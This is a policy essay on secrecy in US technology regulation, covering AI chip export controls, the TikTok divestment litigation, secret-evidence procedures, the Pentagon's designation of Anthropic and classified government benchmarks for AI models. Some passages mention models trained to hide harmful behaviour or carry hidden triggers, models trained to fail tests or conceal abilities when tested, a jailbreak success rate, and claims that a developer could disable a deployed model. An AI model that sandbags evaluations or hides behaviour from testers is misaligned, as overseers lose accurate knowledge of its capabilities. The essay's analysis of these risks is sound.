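Anyone can check the performance figures, because chip companies publish them and independent engineers test the products. Outsiders can also check much about smuggling. On December 8, 2025, the Justice Department announced it had broken up a network accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors must support such accusations in court. A year later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to legislators under oath that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, which he had previously denied, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). The early official warnings about diversion have therefore proved largely correct.

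There is also public evidence of military demand. In June 2022, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a study of thousands of Chinese military purchase records and found that American companies had designed most of the chips the buyers ordered. This kind of research takes time and a good command of Chinese, but no security clearance. The records show that military units wanted the chips, but rarely show how they used them.

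Some claims fall between open and secret evidence. When officials restricted the H20, an outside research group argued that the Chinese company Tencent had "very likely" broken existing supercomputer limits by installing H20s in a facility for training a large model, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The government didn't say whether it agreed. In June 2025 an unnamed State Department official told Reuters that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services, and that procurement records referred to the company more than 150 times. Reuters could not verify this. The official could have listed the records if they were public.

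Outsiders could not check the intelligence on military use, and the wording of the letters made it harder to dispute. Officials said only that a product "may be used in, or diverted to" a dangerous place. A company could not disprove that possibility, and to show that the risk was small, it would need to know how officials had estimated it.

### The reversals

| Date | Change | Officials' public reason |
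|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20 to China | The chips might end up in a supercomputer |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion rule | The rule would burden companies and damage relations with friendly countries |
| July 2025 | Officials promise Nvidia licences for the H20 | Chinese developers should stay dependent on American technology |
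| January 2026 | H200 applications get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of refusal | Controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry |
| November 2026 | Data centres anywhere may need a licence to use US chips for Chinese customers | Renting chips abroad let Chinese companies avoid existing limits |

BIS dropped the Diffusion rule two days before companies had to comply, and promised a replacement, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025). BIS issued three guidance documents the same day. These were not regulations, but the law firm explained that they could still create licence requirements, because many controls depend on what an exporter knows, and a company that had been warned about suspicious customers could no longer claim not to know about them.

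The H20 decision is harder to reconcile with the original warning. In April officials had considered the risk serious enough to stop sales immediately and indefinitely. In July the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the new licences to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, and in August the administration arranged to take 15% of the revenue, but neither arrangement made the chips less useful in a supercomputer.

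President Trump announced the H200 decision on December 8, 2025, the same day the Justice Department described its smuggling case involving that chip. The H200 has the same processing score as the H100, more than three times the 2022 threshold. The January 2026 rule did add some protection by requiring companies to screen their customers, have the chips tested in the United States, and limit shipments to China to half the number they sold to American customers for domestic use, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, said that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology".

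Kessler's argument deserves more credit than his critics give it. By late 2026 the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, and if the aim is to keep China a fixed distance behind, the threshold should rise as the best chips improve. But officials had also justified the controls by citing particular dangers, such as weapons design, and a chip good enough to design a missile remains good enough as it ages. Because officials never published a way to tell which aim a given threshold served, they could raise or lower it without contradicting anything they had said.

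When officials relaxed the controls, they talked about markets, diplomacy and dependence, but did not publish a new assessment of how the Chinese military used American chips. The secret evidence may have changed, the president may have accepted a real danger in return for a trade deal, or officials may have overstated the danger from the start. These explanations would lead a voter to very different opinions of the policy, and the public record does not settle which is right. The record does weaken the claim that the H20 restriction was too urgent to explain, because the public could probably have debated a danger that officials could trade away within three months.

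### The position at the end of 2026

The remote access rule took effect on November 19, 2026. A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. The limit is roughly 750 H100s, according to a calculation from TechCrunch cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the grounds of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and lets BIS impose further requirements by notifying individual companies. It formally repeals the Diffusion rule, including the control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

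The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, two months after it took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The bureau's wording revealed a dispute inside the government, but not either side's arguments.

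BIS's power to issue the rule is also in doubt. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it this authority, apparently because it thought it needed legislation. The exemption from ordinary judicial review will make the question harder to bring to court.

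Nvidia can still legally sell H200 chips to China with a licence, but it announced in November that it had stopped shipping them. It gave no reason. Beijing had also been restricting imports, and about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China.

### The release of the licence data

On the day the remote access rule took effect, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licence records that the 2018 Act normally keeps confidential. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) called this the most detailed disclosure in the Act's history. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to Chinese customers, and BIS had approved about 880,000 by May 2026.

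The buyers attracted most of the attention. Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, and Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD for another 122,000. The committee pointed out that all four were on a Pentagon list of companies it links to China's military. Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), found it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the chips were for such companies. His point is weaker if only the companies listed at the time are counted. Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, report that only Tencent, which accounts for about 17% of the approved chips, was formally on the list when BIS approved the sales. The Pentagon had added the other three in February, withdrawn the list, and added them again in June. The listing doesn't prohibit exports, but it does raise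 the question of what information Commerce had that the Pentagon lacked.

The committee also said that every application had described the risk of diversion as "low", according to *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026) in RedState, a conservative news site. The companies made these assessments themselves. BIS turned down about three quarters of the chips, though some refusals may have had more to do with volume limits than with security. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. The records can't confirm that because they don't include the officials' reasoning. Approved chips were not necessarily delivered, and Kessler told the committee in July that very few chips had been shipped.

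Still, the release made a vague argument much more precise, because critics, reporters and the companies could now debate named buyers and quantities. The figures, the newest of which were six months old, came from commercial applications, so publishing them did not expose an informant.

### The case for secrecy and the case for reasons

Officials sometimes have good reason to act quickly, because publishing a draft restriction gives Chinese buyers time to stockpile chips before it takes effect. Confidentiality encourages companies to give BIS accurate information about their customers, and a published refusal could warn a front company that investigators had noticed it.

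The argument for speed does not apply to every rule, though. Companies had about four months to comply with the Diffusion rule, and BIS had wanted authority over remote access long before November 2026, so officials could have published drafts of both. Nvidia complained in January 2025 that officials had drafted the Diffusion rule in secret. The European Commission objected that the rule restricted sales to some EU members, and said that selling chips to Europe was no security risk. Nvidia and the Commission both wanted officials to justify the restrictions they had chosen.

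Companies and legislators want different things from greater openness. Companies want reasons, and a chance to object before a rule costs them money, but they have little interest in publishing their customers' names. Legislators mostly want the licence data. The current arrangement already gives companies some of what they want in private. According to a committee summary reported in stol.it's *Trump signalisiert Grenzen für Unterstützung von Nvidia-Boss*, Commerce showed Nvidia draft conditions for chip licences, and the company collected the views of Chinese customers, including Alibaba and ByteDance, and passed them to officials. A spokesman defended this as normal practice with applicants. It may well be, and it is unclear whether officials accepted any of the suggestions, but the American public had no chance to comment on the drafts.

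Confidentiality can also protect a company from questions about its conduct. In December 2026 a Republican senator demanded the letters in which Commerce might have warned Nvidia about Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore at the centre of a smuggling investigation. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that Huang defended Nvidia by saying it did not know, a claim the letters would help to test.

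Several bills would change the system. The AI Overwatch Act, which Mast introduced, would let Congress block exports of AI chips to China, as HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026) reports. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS's authority over rented computing power a firmer legal basis. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in 2025, would require a way to verify where exported chips are, which could replace some guesses about diversion with measurements. Any bill that has not passed when the congressional term ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. The bills would mostly give Congress or BIS more power and would do less to inform the public.

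Two smaller changes would help more. BIS could publish its licence decisions after six months, giving the buyer, the number of chips and a short reason, but leaving out names that would compromise an investigation. An is-informed letter could expire after six weeks unless BIS had published a rule and its reasons. Officials could still stop a shipment the same day, and the deadline is realistic because BIS published a rule within six weeks in 2022.

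## TikTok in court: secret evidence before judges

US export law keeps most challenges to chip controls away from judges. When a restriction does reach a court, the government can sometimes show the judge evidence that the other side's lawyers aren't allowed to read. It tried this when defending a 2024 law aimed at TikTok, a video app with about 170 million American users. The law required the app's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the American business or see it shut down.

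### The closed briefing and the public reasons

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 50 to 0 on March 7, 2024, about 48 hours after its sponsors introduced it, according to Roll Call (2024). The committee had spent that morning in a classified hearing with officials from the FBI, the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the South China Morning Post reported. The full House passed the bill six days later, 352 to 65. The Senate passed it in April, 79 to 18, and President Biden signed it.

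Some members of Congress were unmoved by a classified briefing before the House vote, even though a unanimous vote straight after a secret hearing suggests that the secrets were persuasive. Robert Garcia, a California Democrat, told reporters that his opinion had not changed, according to Fortune (2024). His colleague Sara Jacobs said that the things officials had described happen on every social media platform, not just TikTok. Two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, found their own briefings so troubling that they asked the intelligence agencies to declassify the material. Voters could not tell who had judged the evidence better, but Jacobs still helped them by showing what kind of evidence was missing without revealing a secret.

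The committee also published a report with reasons that anyone could examine, and the U.S. Supreme Court quoted several of them in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). TikTok reportedly collected its users' ages, phone numbers, precise locations, contacts and private messages, and Chinese law let the government demand data from companies such as ByteDance. The bill's sponsor, Mike Gallagher, also warned reporters that the country could not risk letting a company beholden to the Chinese Communist Party control a dominant news platform, according to Fortune.

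### Evidence TikTok could not answer

TikTok, ByteDance and a group of users sued, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment. The Justice Department answered with its *Public Redacted Brief for Respondent* (2024) and gave the judges the classified passages separately. TikTok asked the court to refuse the secret material or, failing that, to appoint a special master. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, explains that this independent official could reduce the unfairness of evidence that only one side had seen.

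The company had a reasonable complaint. In *Petitioners' Emergency Motion for Injunction* (2024), TikTok's lawyers wrote that the government had repeatedly admitted having no evidence that China had ever manipulated what Americans saw on TikTok or misused their data. The secret pages might have described Chinese plans or ByteDance's conduct in other countries, or they might have contained very little. The lawyers did not know, so they could not tell whether they had a witness or a document that would rebut the secret evidence.

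### Two rulings on the public record

On December 6, 2024, three judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. Two of them assumed that the law had to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding test for restrictions on speech, and held that it passed, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review*. The third, Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan, upheld it under a less demanding test. The court denied the request for a special master and decided the case using only the public filings.

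The Supreme Court took the case on December 18, heard argument on January 10, 2025, and unanimously upheld the law on January 17, two days before it took effect. In a footnote, the justices wrote that they had relied on the public record "without reference to the classified evidence".

The justices did not need the secret evidence because the test they applied did not require much proof. They decided that the government's wish to keep Americans' data from China had nothing to do with what people said on TikTok, so the law only had to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Public documents showed what data TikTok collected, what Chinese law allowed, and that China had spent years gathering data on Americans. A sale would cut off the flow of data to China, and the government did not have to choose the least restrictive remedy.

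TikTok's best argument was that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to spy. Secret intelligence might have helped to settle the question, but the justices gave substantial deference to Congress's prediction and asked only whether it was a reasonable inference from the evidence. So the government won without its secret evidence partly because it did not have to show how likely the danger was.

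The justices also avoided the harder part of the government's case, that China could secretly change what Americans saw. They reasoned that Congress would have passed the law even if protecting data had been its only reason, since the House report dealt overwhelmingly with data. Gallagher's remarks about a dominant news platform give some reason to doubt this, though one sponsor's remarks do not show what hundreds of other legislators thought.

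Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but wrote separately. He was pleased that the Court declined to consider the classified file, because "efforts to inject secret evidence into judicial proceedings present obvious constitutional concerns". He wrote that the government must usually disclose its evidence so that the other side can show it is untrue, and that Congress or the committee that drafts court rules might look for a fair way to handle classified material. At the hearing, he had pointed out that American allies often have ways to let opposing lawyers see such material, according to Straight Arrow News' *Supreme Court justices express concern about ‘secret evidence’ in TikTok case*. No other justice joined his opinion, and the Court left open whether the government could have won with evidence that TikTok was not allowed to read.

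### A year without enforcement

Gorsuch also complained that the justices had only two weeks to resolve a dispute affecting 170 million people, and he called his views tentative. The deadline that had rushed them then passed with little effect. Biden, who was leaving office the day after the deadline, had said he would not enforce it (Fitzhenry, 2025, *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment*). TikTok went offline in the United States and came back before many users noticed, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025).

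On January 20, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and four later orders extended the pause into January 2026. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified progress towards a sale. Attorney General Pam Bondi assured Apple, Google and other companies in writing that they were not breaking the law by carrying the app. Her letters became public in July 2025, after a Freedom of Information Act request. In August the White House opened its own TikTok account.

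The sale closed on January 22, 2026, a year and three days after the deadline. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15% of a new American company, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. The new company retrains ByteDance's recommendation algorithm on American data. The law forbids the two companies to cooperate on running the algorithm, and some legislators doubted that this arrangement fully separated them.

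The danger may still have been real. A foreign government could build files on Americans over many years, and a firm deadline may have been the only way to make ByteDance bargain. But officials had used urgency to shorten the review. The committee voted within two days and the Supreme Court ruled within a month. Two presidents then declined to enforce the law, and neither published an assessment showing that the risk had fallen. Giving TikTok a few more months to contest the evidence would have made no practical difference to security.

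### Private inspection and the right to unclassified evidence

The simplest way for a court to handle secret evidence is for the judge to read it privately, without the other party. The judge is independent of the ministry and can ask officials to release passages they had no good reason to hide. But she hears only one side. She may notice that a report contradicts itself, but she will rarely know that a remark in an intercepted call was a joke, or that a machine cannot do what an analyst thinks it can.

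American law adds a right to see unclassified evidence. In 2012 Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects. Nobody showed the company the evidence. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process entitled Ralls to notice of the action, the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to reply.

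This right helps a company most when officials have misread ordinary facts, and least when everything important is classified. It may also bring no immediate relief. The court in *Ralls* ordered a fairer procedure but did not cancel the president's order, and the company settled in 2015.

Another federal appeals court had gone a little further in 2012. The Treasury had frozen the assets of Al Haramain, an Islamic charity in Oregon, partly on classified evidence. The court held that officials should have tried to reduce the unfairness, for example by writing an unclassified summary or showing the evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance. But it found that the mistake had not affected the outcome, so the charity stayed on the Treasury's sanctions list.

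### Special advocates and gists

Since 1997, Britain has used security-cleared lawyers called special advocates, at first in deportation cases. They read the secret evidence and argue for the excluded party in the closed hearing. They can press for more disclosure and cross-examine the government's witnesses, so the judge no longer hears only one side. But once they have read the secret material, they need permission to discuss the case with the party. Without it, they can challenge a report's logic but cannot check its facts with the party, who might know that they are false.

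The European Court of Human Rights dealt with this problem in *A v United Kingdom* (2009), a case brought by men whom Britain had detained without trial as suspected terrorists. The court ruled that a special advocate could make up for secrecy only if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. In the court's example, a man accused of attending a training camp at a stated place between stated dates could offer an alibi even if he never learned who had reported him. If he were accused only of belonging to an extremist network, he would have nothing specific to rebut.

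Four months later, in *AF (No 3)*, the House of Lords applied this reasoning to control orders, which restricted where suspects could live and whom they could meet. The government had to give each man a gist, a summary of the secret evidence detailed enough for him to answer it, even if disclosure harmed security. If it refused, it could not rely on the evidence. Lord Hoffmann thought the European court was wrong but accepted that its ruling bound him. The home secretary later revoked AF's order instead of disclosing more.

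That outcome shows both the value of a gist and its drawback. A government may have to choose between protecting an informant and acting against a dangerous suspect. British courts have therefore not required a gist in every case. In 2010 the Court of Appeal extended the requirement to Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that the Treasury had cut off from Britain's financial markets. But in 2011 the Supreme Court refused a gist to an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and was suing for discrimination. A company that has to withdraw its main product would probably have a much stronger claim to a gist than one that loses a single government contract.

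Bank Mellat's case also suggests that courts sometimes look at secret material unnecessarily. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court held its first closed hearing, at the government's request, to consider a secret judgment against the bank. The justices ruled for the bank, and Lord Neuberger wrote that the closed hearing had been pointless because nothing in the secret judgment could have affected their reasoning.

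### Kadi and the burden of proof

The EU's highest court put the burden of proof on the authorities in *Kadi II* (2013). In 2001 the UN had listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets. European officials eventually sent him a short summary of the UN's reasons. He replied in detail, but they kept him on the list. The court ruled that judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons is specific enough and has a solid factual basis. The authorities may show the judges secret evidence and give the person only a summary, but the judges must then consider how much less weight to give that evidence because the person could not answer it. Judges ignore any evidence that the authorities refuse to show them.

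Kadi won because officials had produced no evidence for their reasons against him, though the court found most of those reasons detailed enough. This approach is probably the best of the group, because it gives officials a reason to disclose evidence. But it is slow. By the time of the ruling, Kadi's assets had been frozen for more than ten years, and the UN had removed him from its list nine months earlier. And since one well-founded reason is enough to uphold a listing, officials can add several weak ones at little risk.

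### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 tested American procedures on an AI company. The military had used Anthropic's model, Claude, on classified networks under a policy that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to drop those two limits. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Claude. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. On March 3 he signed formal designations under two laws.

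The court in the California case did not rely on secret intelligence. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government had filed its entire record on the public docket. The government's rationale took up four pages in a March 2 memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. Anthropic first saw it after suing.

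The government's argument ran as follows. AI models are opaque, and a supplier could alter one in ways that are hard to detect. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation if it thought someone had crossed its limits. He gave four reasons for distrusting the company:

- It insisted on terms stricter than the law.
- It wanted the military to call for approval before making an exception.
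- It aired the dispute in the press during private talks.
- One of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation.

Government lawyers added that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. They argued that the Pentagon would have reached the same view even if Anthropic had stayed silent, and that the Pentagon's willingness to keep negotiating showed it was not punishing speech. They also said that ordinary purchasing rules would not deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, and that a chance to appeal afterwards was enough process. Judges, they argued, should defer to the military's predictions about risk.

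The concern about opaque models is serious. Anthropic's own researchers showed in 2024 that a model can be trained to hide harmful behaviour that survives standard safety training. But that is true of any supplier's models, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than the others. The claim about interference during an operation did not hold up. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it could not reach, change or switch off a model once the military had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new version first. Michael made the interference claim in a sworn statement on March 17 and left it out of his next one, a week later.

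On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had misapplied the law. She noted that the day after the designation, Michael had told Anthropic the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Officials had shown no urgency that would excuse the lack of notice, and since they had published the whole record, they could not plausibly say that secrecy had prevented them from giving it.

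The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The wording of the two laws explains much of the difference.

| | Defence procurement law (Section 3252) | Federal supply-chain security law (Section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" the technology |
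| Court | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful | Lawful, by 2 to 1 |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. He accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" and said the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By then the government had abandoned its claim about tampering after installation. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates, according to the law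 firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's analysis, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had said at the May hearing that she saw no evidence of maliciousness, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The majority's reading is grammatically defensible but very broad, because every AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. Lin's reading better fits Congress's concerns, though she was interpreting a narrower law.

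Contractors still may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, though the surviving designation does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the dispute raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018.

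### How the procedures would work for an AI model

Suppose Michael's memo had been classified and a judge had read it alone. She would have seen the claim that a hostile company could switch off the military's AI during a battle, with nothing in the memo to show it was false. Anthropic's engineers knew it was false, and they could say so because the memo was public. Having a judge review evidence in private is therefore a poor safeguard when the dispute is about what a model can do.

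The right recognised in *Ralls* would have been enough here, since officials could have sent Anthropic the memo before they acted. Lin thought the company could readily have corrected the mistake. The appeals court's majority reportedly held that advance notice would not have changed Hegseth's decision, so its absence was harmless. Anthropic argues in its petition, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that this ruling conflicts with the court's own precedents on due process. Unfortunately, the majority's approach also makes an official's failure to listen easier to excuse the more firmly he has made up his mind.

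Under *Kadi II*, a court would have rejected the claim about switching Claude off, because officials had no evidence for it. Anthropic might still have lost, because it admitted that it trains restrictions into its models, and one true reason would have been enough if the law covered it. The two American courts disagreed mainly about what their laws covered.

A harder case would involve real secrets, such as an informant's report that someone had planted a hidden trigger in a model. A useful gist would identify the version, the behaviour and roughly what sets it off. The company could then test that version without learning who the informant was. "The model may be vulnerable to manipulation" would be as useless to the company's engineers as the claim about an extremist network was to the detainees. A special advocate would also need an engineer with security clearance, because few barristers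 can tell whether a test of a model was sound.

If the trigger is too dangerous to publish, officials can still usually give it to the company under a court order, since the company already has the model and has to repair it. Officials have a stronger case for withholding the trigger if they suspect that someone inside the company planted it. The judge could then choose an outside laboratory to run the test and let the company question the method and the results.

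## Secret and published government tests of AI models

Courts usually examine a restriction after officials impose it, but governments can gather evidence earlier by testing AI models before companies release them. Test results should be easier for outsiders to check than an intercepted phone call. In 2026, however, the US government classified its main test of how well models can hack, and its civilian testing centre stopped publishing results. Britain's testing institute published detailed results for one of the models that had most alarmed US officials.

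### The executive order of June 2, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company gave it only to selected organisations. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft of the government's response would have required official review of such models, and a later one included a request for 90 days of access. President Trump signed a milder version on June 2.

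The order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to set up a system for reviewing models. They were the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had two main tasks:

- **A classified benchmarking process.** A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and this one measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The departments also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.
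- **A voluntary framework for developers.** A company can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who will use it early.

The 30 days run before the company gives the model to its trusted partners, who might include a bank or a power company. Public release comes later, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves.

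The order also says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A company can therefore decline the review and still release its model. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts or early access to federal cybersecurity resources. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, feared that officials could use their say over trusted partners against companies they were quarrelling with. His fear seems plausible after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

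The promise is also narrower than it sounds, because it limits only how officials may interpret one section of one order. It doesn't affect any powers they have under other laws, as Anthropic discovered later the same month.

### A threshold that developers may not see

Suppose the NSA's benchmark has 100 tasks and the threshold is 60. A company submits a model that solves 62, and officials tell it only that the model qualifies. The company doesn't know how far above the threshold the model scored, so it can't tell whether a small change would bring the score below it. It also can't plan for its next model, which may already be in training.

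The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so one company may get its full score and another only the verdict. The second company can't sue for its full score, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court. Levi and colleagues advise developers to consider getting security clearances for their staff. Getting clearances is inconvenient for a large company and may be impossible for a start-up whose best engineers are foreign citizens.

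Citizens learn even less. They can't tell whether the threshold covers any model that writes a convincing phishing email or only models that can take over a power company's network without help, which would be very different policies. Senator Mark Warner has publicly described one NSA test, but his recollection is a poor substitute for a published standard.

### The case for secret tests

Officials have good reasons to hide the questions. Published test questions tend to end up in the data that companies use to train models, and a model can then score well on an ordinary benchmark by recalling answers without having the skill. A company that wants its model to stay below a danger threshold might instead be tempted to train it to fail the 100 published tasks while leaving it able to do almost everything else a hacker might want.

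Realistic tasks can also reveal weaknesses in a country's defences. If a task copies the control system of a real water company, publishing it helps attackers target that system. The NSA may also have built its own hacking techniques into the tests, which publication would expose.

The NSA could publish the pass mark and still keep its questions secret. Exam boards publish the syllabus and old papers but not this year's questions, and the NSA could do much the same. It could say which skills it tests, how many tasks there are, how well human experts do on them and what score makes a model covered. Nvidia designed chips to fall just below published export limits, and an AI company might try something similar. But if the company doesn't know the questions, the simplest way to score below the line is to make the model worse at hacking, which is what the government wants. The company could also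 train the model to hide its abilities whenever it seems to be under test. That is a real danger, but the company could do it without knowing the pass mark.

A columnist at Semafor pointed out that governments don't approve medicines or test cars in secret. He thought the secrecy was less sinister than it looked, because the government's methods were still so immature that there was little to hide. He may be right, but that would be a reason to publish more, because outside researchers can't improve weak tests they haven't seen.

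### The framework stays private

The agencies had until August 1 to finish the voluntary framework. Two days later, a White House official announced that they had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

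The order classified the benchmarking process but not the framework, which is supposed to cover matters such as confidentiality and how agencies protect a company's intellectual property. When Axios asked about this, the official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

On August 4, officials discussed the framework with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). The officials told the companies they would not publish the framework. They also said they would hold a public event to promote it later that month, Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports. The next day, Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, wrote of "secret safety measures" and reported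 that lawmakers were criticising the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

Smaller companies complained, more practically, that they could hardly volunteer for a process they had not read. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. This is an odd group to exclude, because developers can't take back a model's weights once they have published them, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it when something goes wrong.

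It is hard to find a good reason to withhold the whole framework. General rules on confidentiality contain no trade secrets or hacking instructions. A few passages, such as those on catching a disloyal employee, might help a thief, but officials could black them out.

The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit group, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was still private on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed some of what outsiders did not know: which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, and whether a company that joined could still share its models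 with foreign governments.

### CAISI stops publishing results

The US government already had a civilian body for testing models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the Commerce Department, which founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments and had agreements to test unreleased models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

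CAISI did not publish all this work, but what it did publish was often informative. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The public could see from these figures how large the problem was and how the Chinese company's model compared with the alternatives. But the administration was happy to advertise a result that made American products look good, so the report doesn't prove that CAISI could have been as frank about an American company.

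About a week after Trump signed the June order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. This account comes from unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together, but did not address the claim.

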